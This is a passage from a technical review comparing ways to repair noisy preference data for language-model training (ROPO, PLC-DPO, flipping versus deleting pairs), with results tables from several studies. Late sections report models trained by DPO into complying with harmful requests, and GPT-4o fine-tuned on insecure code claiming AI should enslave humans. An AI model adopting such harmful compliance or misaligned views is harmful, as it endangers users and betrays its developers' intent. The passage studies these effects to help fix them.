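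One experiment tested the effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, of which 2,500 were selected based on a classifier's confidence. The selection rule didn't explicitly favour any class, but the mix of classes became increasingly uneven. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

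ROPO keeps 80% of the original pairs in each round, which should help in the same way. But original data cannot fully make up for bad selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model against deliberately harmful data selection.

#### Biased and changing selectors

A selector with a consistent bias eventually passes it on to the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression, where a verifier accepts generated data that fit its own estimate of the true parameters. Early rounds can bring the model closer to the truth because the verifier removes random error, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence.

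Yi and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits followed the same course. A model that began with 500 real images improved quickly under a strong verifier, then levelled off. After 40 rounds its error score was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the model levelled off earlier or got worse. Their verifier brings in knowledge from outside the model, which ROPO's selection step does not, so their theory is no reason to expect a similar improvement from ROPO's new pairs.

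Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, are more optimistic about training without outside feedback. They prove that when a model trains on its own judgments of its responses, the result of a single round depends heavily on the initial model's quality, but this dependence shrinks exponentially over further rounds. They attribute the success to growing internal consistency. This is reassuring for models that start out poor, but a consistent model can still judge responses differently from people, for example by always favouring longer ones.

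*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) considers a model's owner who filters its outputs and a public with different preferences that chooses among them. It proves that no repeated selection of the Bradley-Terry type can at once preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point. Repairing preference data also involves two selectors, the annotators and the model, though in ROPO the annotators choose only once.

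Using several models does not remove the problem. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) finds that when models train on one another's selected outputs, stronger selection does not always bring a model closer to its users' preferences. This could matter for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models.

Ferbach and colleagues also assume that the reward stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets people's preferences change along with the model. The loop can then settle in a different place, and drifting preferences become a risk in addition to the loss of diversity. ROPO's scores change too, since every update to the model changes the implicit rewards that select the next pairs. A mistaken preference learned in one round can therefore affect both the responses the model writes in the next round and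 the scores ROPO uses to choose among them.

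## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers often add errors. They swap the chosen and rejected labels in a randomly chosen share of pairs, train a model with each method on the same altered data, and compare the models' answers. Because they know which labels they swapped, they can also check whether a method identifies them. In these tests, ROPO as a whole performs well despite random flips, but its regeneration step makes no clear difference.

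Most results are win rates, so their meaning depends on the opponent. Liang and colleagues compare their models with fixed texts, either an older OpenAI model's answers or the dataset's own summaries. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, compare each model with one trained by DPO, so 50% means the model is as good as DPO. If the DPO model also learned from flipped labels, a method's win rate can rise with the noise simply because the DPO model gets worse.

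### ROPO on three datasets

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, TL;DR and Alpaca Comparison, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses from GPT-4 and other models. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. The figures below come from the revised preprint.

| Dataset and model | DPO, no flips | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | ROPO, no flips | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
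| UltraFeedback, Mistral | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Alpaca Comparison, Mistral | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| Alpaca Comparison, Llama | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| TL;DR, Mistral | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| TL;DR, Llama | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

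Flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's score by 4 to 22 points and ROPO's by at most 3.4. ROPO also beat the three other methods tested, IPO and two noise-robust variants of DPO, in every setting. Most of these leads are too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error of each figure is about one to two points with 500 test prompts for TL;DR and 805 for the other two datasets.

The rival method cDPO, which treats each label as correct with a fixed probability below 100%, may have been weaker in these experiments than it should have been. The preprint's cDPO formula gives the larger weight to the reversed label, which may only be a misprint. But cDPO also did surprisingly badly for Mistral on UltraFeedback, scoring 63.6% with 20% of labels flipped, against DPO's 86.2%. When Nishimori and colleagues tested both methods, the scores never differed by more than 1.6 points.

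ROPO's lead on TL;DR was large even without flipped labels, at 16 points for Mistral and 22 for Llama. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels are very noisy. That is plausible, but ROPO could also lead because it is a better training method even on clean data, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

After one pass over TL;DR without flips, the Llama model trained with ROPO already had a 74% win rate, compared with 49% for the DPO model. ROPO has to train a model before it can rank the pairs, so its loss function probably accounts for much of that 25-point gap. With 20% of labels flipped, later passes widened ROPO's lead. Between the first and third passes, Mistral's win rate rose from 68.8% to 77.8% under ROPO and fell from 56.8% to 48.6% under DPO, as one would expect if DPO was memorizing wrong labels.

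GPT-4 judged all these comparisons and also supplied the scores behind the labels in UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison. On those two datasets, a high win rate means the model learned GPT-4's preferences despite the flips. If GPT-4 favours long answers, the model learns that bias from the unflipped labels and wins more comparisons because of it. TL;DR is a better check because its labels come from people, though the judge is still GPT-4.

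### What regeneration added

To see what each part of ROPO contributes, Liang and colleagues added the parts one at a time for Mistral on UltraFeedback:

| Training method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| loss and filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| loss, filtering and regeneration | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

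The table doesn't support their conclusions that every part improves the results and that filtering helps most. Regeneration lowered the score at 40% flips. Changing the loss raised it by 1.4 points at 20% flips and 3.7 at 40%, roughly twice the gain from adding the filter. Without flips, the robust loss scored below DPO, but that DPO score is the published result of another team's model, Zephyr-7B-β, so the comparison isn't matched.

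Regeneration helped most when no labels were flipped. On the 805 test prompts, counting a tie as half a win, it gained the equivalent of 13 wins with no flips and 3.5 wins at 20% flips, and lost 3 wins at 40%. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so the difference between two of them has an error of about 1.5 points if they are independent. The largest gain, 1.6 points, is about the same size as that error. The apparent decline from a gain to a loss is no clearer, at 2 points with an error of about 2.2.

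All the models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might be more precise. But training also varies from run to run, and the table gives only one figure per setting. When Cho and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.9 points for ROPO and 2.7 for DPO. A reliable test of a one-point effect at these win rates would need around 7,200 prompts and several training runs.

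The last two rows also differ in dataset size. Regeneration keeps the dataset at its full size of about 64,000 pairs, while filtering alone leaves 51,200, so a pass with regeneration trains on 25% more pairs. That alone could produce a small gain. The table also doesn't include a version that picks one of the six candidate pairs at random, which would show whether selecting by loss helps.

However, the experiment may not give regeneration much chance to help. A flipped pair still contains both original responses, so swapping the labels back repairs it completely. New text is most valuable when both responses are bad, and flipping labels creates no such pairs. Liang and colleagues also introduced regeneration to save rare prompts, such as the one about hiring a mechanic. Teaching the model to handle hiring questions fairly would hardly change an average over 805 general prompts. The ablation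 is therefore weak evidence against regeneration, but it also gives no good reason to prefer regeneration to deletion.

### Changing only the loss

Nishimori and colleagues tested ROPO's loss without its filtering or regeneration. They compared it with two symmetric losses, which according to the theorems preserve the correct ranking under random label flips. One was the sigmoid loss, which is ROPO's regularizer on its own, and the other was the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat ends.

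The first experiment used a task with a known right answer, so no judge was needed. Each pair consisted of two images of handwritten digits, and the larger digit was the better "response". A small network was trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes. With no labels flipped, the network trained with the logistic loss, which DPO uses, picked the larger digit in 89.8% of new pairs, and the one trained with the sigmoid loss did so in 91.2%. With 40% of the labels flipped, the figures fell to 58.3% and 68.8%.

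In theory, the logistic loss also keeps the right ranking under random flips with unlimited data. Its fall to 58% shows how far a real network can be from that ideal when trained on the same wrong labels a hundred times. Symmetry doesn't guarantee good results either. A third symmetric loss, which is linear, reached only 77.7% without flips and 61.6% with 40% of labels flipped.

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 20,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and one pass over the data. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' answers with reference responses on 1,024 test prompts, and the researchers averaged the results over ten sets of sampled answers.

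| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's full loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |
| ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |

The full ROPO loss also beat DPO here, by 1.8 points with flips and 1.6 without on HH-RLHF, and by 2.6 with flips and 2.9 without on UltraFeedback. Because the margins were nearly the same with and without flips, ROPO's loss was somewhat better overall in this experiment but did not tolerate the added noise much better. With the sigmoid loss, performance fell least on HH-RLHF and was clearly ahead of ROPO's at high flip rates on UltraFeedback. This agrees with the theory, since the part of DPO that ROPO mixes in is not noise-tolerant. The ten sets of answers measure only the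 variation from sampling a trained model, so differences of a point could still come from the training run.

Surprisingly, Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. One possible reason comes from theory. By the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, 20,000 pairs with 40% of labels flipped are worth only 800 clean ones, and the correction enlarges the training update from every pair, including the mislabeled ones. The flip rate also counts only the deliberate flips, not the errors already in the datasets.

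### Correcting the labels

If reversed labels are the only problem, they can be swapped back. PerpCorrect, a method from 2024, looks for pairs to swap by comparing the two responses' perplexity, which measures how poorly a helper model predicts each one. Developers first train the helper on a small set of pairs with verified labels. If the chosen response then has much higher perplexity than the rejected one, the label is probably reversed. Unlike ROPO, PerpCorrect has a reference that doesn't depend on the noisy labels, but someone has to check the verified pairs.

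PLC-DPO needs no verified pairs. It uses the margin of the model in training, as ROPO does, but it corrects the label within the loss and writes no new text. For each pair, it measures how many standard deviations $z$ the margin lies above or below the recent average. It then gives weights to three possibilities: that the label is right (clean), that it is reversed (flip), or that there is no real preference (tie). With the default settings, and assuming that all three start out equally likely, the weights are

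$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto e^{z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto e^{-z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto e^{-|z|/1.15}$$

The clean weight multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, the flip weight multiplies the DPO loss with the labels swapped, and the tie weight multiplies a loss that shrinks the margin towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO for the first 7% of steps. After that, the corrected loss gradually replaces plain DPO, up to a limit of 85%, and replaces less of it when none of the three possibilities is clearly the most likely.

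Suppose the margins average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the mislabeled garage pair has a margin of −0.2. (These margins are smaller than in earlier examples because Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01.) Then $z$ is −2 and the flip weight is 99%. DPO would pull the model towards the discriminatory response with a weight of 0.55, while PLC-DPO at full strength would pull it towards the fair one with a weight of about 0.29.

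Because the method compares each margin with the average, it can also give a high flip weight to labels that the model agrees with. In the same example, a pair with a margin of 0.25 would get a flip weight of 70%, although the model ranks the two responses as the label does. Such a pair has little effect on training because the ordinary DPO loss and the corrected loss nearly cancel, so the model learns almost nothing from it even if the label is correct.

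Cho and colleagues flipped labels in two public datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. Each figure below is a win rate against a DPO model trained on the same data, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Training data | ROPO | PLC-DPO | Dr.DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, no flips | 25.9 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Nectar, 20% flips | 56.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 | 49.4 |
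| Nectar, 30% flips | 69.3 | 72.3 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| ORPO-mix, no flips | 50.3 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flips | 62.0 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flips | 68.7 | 69.5 | 51.9 | 49.8 |

With flipped labels, ROPO and PLC-DPO performed about equally well and much better than the other methods, which is useful evidence for ROPO because it comes from a competing team. On Nectar without flips, however, ROPO lost about three-quarters of its comparisons with DPO, so a method that protects against heavy noise can do serious harm when there is less noise. These results are probably weak evidence about regeneration, because Cho and colleagues describe ROPO as a robust loss with iterative filtering, and they trained every method for a single pass, which leaves little time to learn from replaced pairs.

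RE-PO's results differ depending on who ran the test. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that adding RE-PO's estimates of label reliability to existing methods raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by up to 7 points. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, however, RE-PO performed almost the same as DPO in most settings.

PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO looks larger in another of their tests, which used Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared every model with a DPO model trained on unflipped labels. PLC-DPO scored 66.9% and ROPO 55.6% with 5% of labels flipped, and 61.9% and 56.9% with 30% flipped. But the test had only 80 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of more than 5 points. Both methods also scored higher at 20% flips than at 5%, which is more likely chance than a benefit of wrong labels.

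PLC-DPO appears to handle ties mostly by giving less weight to the label being correct, and only slightly by identifying them as ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. They also applied a PLC-DPO model trained on the original data to such a mixture. The average tie weight was 0.094 for the true ties and 0.084 for the other pairs. The flip weight differed more, averaging 0.194 for the true ties and 0.127 for the other pairs.

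### Does the model merely confirm itself?

PLC-DPO, like ROPO, uses the model being trained to judge the labels. It may therefore "correct" labels that contradict the model's mistakes, which would reinforce those mistakes. Cho and colleagues looked for this problem in several ways.

With 20% of labels flipped at random, the average flip weight was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the weights distinguish the two groups, but only roughly. Unflipped pairs still received about 62% of the total flip weight because they made up 80% of the data, though some of them presumably had wrong labels from the start.

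The researchers also delayed the corrections until 30% of the way through training. If early mistakes were causing later ones, a longer period of plain DPO should change how well the method finds flipped labels. The 73% figure stayed the same, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. In the standard setup, only 1.9% of all correction happened in the first fifth of training, so early errors had little chance to spread. These results don't rule out the model learning a mistaken preference from the data during plain DPO.

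Cho and colleagues checked PLC-DPO's flip weights against a separate reward model on 8,000 held-out, unflipped pairs. The reward model disagreed with the dataset's label on 22.9% of them, and PLC-DPO gave a higher flip weight to a disputed pair than to an undisputed one 78% of the time. The flip weights therefore partly agreed with the judgments of a separate model. But the same reward model also judged most of the win rates. If it has a bias that PLC-DPO's models share, both the check and the benchmark results would look better than they should.

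A smaller test with a different judge suggests that this matters for close comparisons. Among Qwen2.5-7B models trained on unflipped UltraFeedback data, PLC-DPO led ROPO by 2.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 when the reward model was the judge. The lead was 0.25 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 of the prompts. Both methods scored well above DPO with either judge.

### When the flips are not random

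A random flip usually contradicts what the model has learned from similar pairs, so it tends to have a high loss. But a model can learn errors that follow a pattern, such as the length bias described earlier, and the wrong labels then have a low loss.

Detection can fail when the flipped pairs are "hard" ones rather than random ones, as one of Cho and colleagues' own tests shows. A flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one only 29% of the time at a flip rate of 5%, 37% at 10%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. Detection was therefore no better than guessing at a flip rate of 20%, and much worse at 5% and 10%. At 5%, the average flip weight was 0.074 for the flipped pairs and 0.275 for the others, so the method rated the wrong labels as more reliable than the right ones.

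Cho and colleagues emphasize that detection improves as noise increases, and they caution that the flips they added are not a complete record of which labels are wrong. The incomplete record may explain part of the result. If a pair is hard because its original label contradicts what the model has learned, flipping the label makes it agree with the model, and in some cases the flipped label may be correct. But an annotator's wrong label also agrees with the model when the model makes the same mistake. ROPO's filter would have the same difficulty with such labels, because they have a low loss and stay in the dataset.

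Liang and colleagues report that ROPO outperformed every baseline on the four practical kinds of noise in the ICML version, and that its advantage grew with the noise rate. ROPO's success is therefore less likely to depend entirely on the flips being random. But these results are for the whole method, so they don't show whether the new pairs contributed.

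## Retraining on real datasets after deleting or flipping pairs

Besides reversed labels, real datasets contain vague prompts, near-ties and pairs of bad answers. Researchers test a cleaning method on such data indirectly, by retraining a model on the cleaned data and comparing it with one trained on the original. Deleting suspect pairs usually works better than flipping them, although flipping worked better in one study where the suspect pairs shared a clear error. These studies did not test regeneration, but they show what deletion and flipping can achieve with fewer resources.

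### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li cleaned HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built around harmful prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses in each cleaned dataset and then applied DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the finished model's answers.

They tested both deletion and flipping with five ways of detecting bad pairs, and the table shows the average rewards for four of them. The first uses GPT-4o as a judge. The second, the reward gap, uses models trained on the dataset's own labels. The other two use a committee of six public reward models and flag a pair if at least four of them (majority) or all six (unanimous) prefer the rejected response.

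| Detector and treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| reward gap, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| majority, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
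| unanimous, delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| unanimous, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Deleting the pairs that most of the committee disputed gave the best result of all 13 methods on every dataset. Deletion beat flipping in 16 of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four datasets. Deletion did better than no cleaning in 13 cases, while flipping did so in only 3.

The committee also beat the reward gap on every dataset. This suggests that outside models are better at finding bad pairs than models trained on the doubtful labels, though some of the committee's models are also much larger. ROPO's filter has the same weakness as the reward gap, since it also relies on a model trained on those labels.

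In further tests, majority deletion raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset. It helped even with Robust DPO, which uses a noise-tolerant loss, raising the reward on HH-RLHF from 4.2 to 5.4. Across five base models, the gains were consistent on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but mixed on the other two datasets.

The gain on UltraFeedback is doubtful even for Llama-3-8B. When Yeh and Li rated the answers with a different reward model, the model trained on the uncleaned data scored higher than all 13 alternatives. GPT-4o's comparisons are inconclusive because Yeh and Li count ties as successes, so a model no better than the original can score well above 50%. On UltraFeedback, every method scored at least 58% by this count, but only three raised the average reward.

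Removing wrong labels may also not account for all of the gains. One method ignores the labels and keeps only the 6,000 most complex prompts. On HH-RLHF this is less than 4% of the data, yet the average reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72. Without a comparison with random deletion, it is hard to tell how much of any gain comes from better labels rather than better prompts or less training.

The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are particularly puzzling. Flipping the pairs disputed by a majority cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.18, but deleting only the unanimously disputed pairs cut it to 3.27. Deleting all the majority-disputed pairs, which include the unanimously disputed ones, gave the best result. Mistaken flips can't explain the second drop, because deletion doesn't create wrong labels. Scoring error probably doesn't explain the drops either, since two other reward models also gave these models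 low scores. Small changes to the data might switch a model between refusing harmful requests and complying with them, but this is only a guess. The drop to 3.18 is therefore a poor guide to how much flipping usually lowers the reward.

### Deleting disputed pairs from newer datasets

In a simpler comparison, Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model to find pairs whose rejected response scored higher than the chosen one, then trained two models on five datasets with and without those pairs. They measured the results with 14 benchmarks instead of a reward model. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and most have fixed right answers. The table gives the average scores.

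| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, all pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, disputed pairs deleted | Qwen-2.5-7B, all pairs | Qwen-2.5-7B, disputed pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

Deletion helped in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, although it removed 20 to 30% of the pairs from most of the datasets. On a sixth dataset, HelpSteer3, deleting the disputed pairs raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen, but keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7. This suggests that having less data does not help by itself.

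Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the best pairs in all five. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the originals, but models trained on it score higher, by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. Leaving out the reward model's check lowered scores by just over 3 points for both models. However, a version that used only this check did worse than TuluDPO.

UltraMix also shows that deleting pairs can make a dataset worse. The first version kept only undisputed pairs with good prompts, which left too few information-seeking and reasoning prompts, and models trained on it followed instructions less well than those trained on TuluDPO. After adding more mathematics and programming pairs, Djuhera and colleagues added just 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality, which raised the overall score by another 0.7 points for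 Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. A method that repaired pairs instead of deleting them could keep such prompts, but they did not test one.

### Tracing one harmful behaviour to its training pairs

A model with good average scores can still behave harmfully on specific prompts. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes an example in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

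Xiao and Aranguri looked for the training pairs responsible:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests with an added instruction about format or style, all of which the model refused before DPO and answered after it.
2. They ran both answers through the pre-DPO model and averaged its activations, the numbers it computes internally, over each answer.
3. They subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's average. The mean of the 150 differences gave a direction that represents the behaviour.
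4. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed in the direction from step 3.

To check the direction, they added it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests, but only when the extra instruction was present.

They then edited the data, repeated DPO and tested the model on 120 new prompts, with 100 answers to each. Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the labels of those pairs instead cut it by 78%.

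Xiao and Aranguri also tried smaller edits, of 3,000 and 12,000 pairs, and compared their ranking method with an LLM judge that scored the toxicity of responses and a gradient-based estimate of each pair's influence. When they deleted only 3,000 pairs, both alternatives reduced harmful answers more than their method did. At 30,000 pairs, their method achieved the largest reduction. It was also cheaper, costing about $30 for the full dataset once they had found the direction, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

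A third kind of edit removed every pair containing a response from any of four language models, out of the 20 used to generate the dataset. It cut harmful answers by 84%, but it probably removed far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000, would have included at least one of the four. Different ways of ranking the pairs also produced different sets of four models, so the result is weak evidence that any particular model's responses caused the harmful answers.

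Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that many labels were reversed. But deleting a pair only removes its influence, while swapping its labels also trains the model in the opposite direction. Swapping could therefore reduce harmful answers more than deleting does, even if some of the original labels were right.

The pairs themselves are better evidence. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refused. But one of the five requests was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some people would consider acceptable satire.

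As a side effect, swapping slightly lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, and the score fell further as more pairs were swapped. Both swapping and deletion made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### When flipping works

Whether to flip or delete depends mainly on how many of the suspect pairs are truly reversed. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 20 of 100 pairs, and 10% of the other 80 had wrong labels. Measured in clean pairs, by the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, the best choice for the 20 flagged pairs is then:

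| Share of flagged pairs truly reversed | Best choice |
|---|---|
| below 31% | leave them alone |
| 31% to 69% | delete them |
| above 69% | flip them |

Between 50% and 69%, flipping beats doing nothing, but deletion is better still. The exact thresholds depend on the example and assume random errors.

Flipping doesn't help when the two answers are nearly tied or both bad, and it does harm when the original label was right. Deletion is therefore the better choice when a detector flags many such pairs. Cho and colleagues handle near-ties separately in PLC-DPO.

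Yeh and Li found such cases when they read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority of the committee disputed. Many of the prompts were simple greetings, vague questions, or requests for a list of product descriptions with no information about the products. Models tend to answer these with generic or invented text, so neither response is worth choosing. Some of the disputed labels were correct. In this experiment, a mistaken flip did damage twice, because the model first learned to imitate the wrong response and then learned to prefer it in DPO.

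HH-RLHF seems to contain more pairs whose labels are actually reversed. Flipping the majority-disputed pairs raised the average reward from 6.00 to 7.01, nearly as much as deleting them. For unanimously disputed pairs, flipping gave a higher reward than deletion (6.84 against 6.28). This fits an earlier check by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 disagreed with the original label on 84% of the 500 pairs with the most negative reward scores. If GPT-4 was right, the share of reversed labels among such pairs is well above the 69% threshold.

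Yeh and Li suggest that a committee is also better than a single judge at removing pairs with two harmful answers. They argue that a single judge has to pick one answer and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But if the votes are random and independent, at least four of six models would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. The explanation could still hold if the single judge often gave both answers the same score, since a tied pair stays in the dataset. The committee may also have done better because it deleted fewer good pairs by mistake.

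### What deletion cannot undo

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied a similar safety problem in Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3. They used a tool that breaks a model's activations down into recognizable concepts, such as refusing a request or using bold text. They compared how often each concept appears in chosen and rejected responses, and from this they could predict, before training, most of what DPO would change.

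One prediction was that models would comply with harmful requests more often, and tests confirmed it. In one pair, the prompt is a request to find a drug dealer in a fictional world without ethics. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built Dolci, attributes part of the increase in harmful compliance to such pairs. They may also help explain why the larger Olmo chat model's safety score dropped after preference training.

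Bhalla and colleagues retrained four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using different remedies. One deletes the harmful pairs. Another, reward shaping, keeps them but adjusts the reward during training according to how strongly a response expresses a concept. A third shifts the model's activations during training. Only reward shaping fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.

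Their explanation is that deletion can stop the data from teaching compliance but can't teach refusal. Reward shaping can teach refusal because developers can make it stronger than needed to cancel the data's push toward compliance. This may also be why swapping labels had a larger effect than deletion on OLMo 2.

Deletion can also fail because the model learns the same behaviour from other data. Dolci contains a group of fan-fiction prompts in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses contain the scene, and the rejected ones are refusals. Bhalla and colleagues deleted these examples by searching for typical phrases, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO. Deleting, flipping or regenerating preference pairs would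 leave those earlier examples in place.

After DPO, models also gave more web links in answers about sensitive subjects, and almost none of the links were real. The best remedy reduced the number of links, but not to the level before DPO. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same work, suggests that rewriting some of the data may be necessary and calls targeted rewrites a promising next step. An editor could remove the false links from a chosen response and keep the useful advice. Deleting the pair would lose that advice, and flipping it could train the model to prefer a response that is worse in other ways.

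### What regeneration has to beat

Flipping the labels repairs a truly reversed pair without generating new text. When every flagged pair is flipped, the error rate among them is the share whose original labels were right. If 84% of the flagged pairs are reversed, as GPT-4's judgments suggest for the worst pairs in HH-RLHF, that error rate is 16%. The earlier estimates for ROPO's new pairs on TL;DR were at least 20% after one pass and 44% for the finished models. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to regenerate responses when swapping two labels would fix the pair.

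Regenerating responses won't fix a bad prompt. If a user asks for product descriptions without naming any products, a new answer will probably be as generic or invented as the old ones. Deleting such pairs is better, unless the new chosen response asks for the missing information.

Generating new text has a clearer advantage when both answers to a good prompt are bad, but only if the method writes a new chosen response, which ROPO never does.

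Writing a new chosen response requires some way of judging it, and the judge may be the source of the original errors. In the OLMo 2 data, GPT-4o graded the responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. If GPT-4o favoured following instructions over refusing, as it appears to have done in the harmful pairs, using the same judge and grading rules to pick new responses could recreate the problem. Developers would need a different judge for these prompts, or at least rules for when a refusal is the better answer.

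## Matched comparisons of deleting and replacing bad answers

The clearest comparisons of deletion and replacement come from supervised fine-tuning, which uses a single answer to each prompt. Researchers pick a fixed set of bad answers and vary only what they do with them. In most of these tests, replacing the bad answers with good ones changed the model's behaviour much more than deleting them did.

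These experiments don't use preference pairs, so the size of the effects may be quite different in DPO, but the reason correcting works better than deleting may carry over. Correcting a bad example, like swapping labels, pushes the model in the right direction, which deleting the example does not. Replacing a pair's chosen response with a better one should have a similar advantage over deleting the pair.

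### Emergent misalignment

Most of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where every answer contained a security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

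Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model learns from the intent the answers seem to express, not just from their content.

Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical, financial and legal advice. Emergent misalignment is a convenient test for data repair because researchers know exactly which training examples are bad.

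### Deleting or rewriting the same answers

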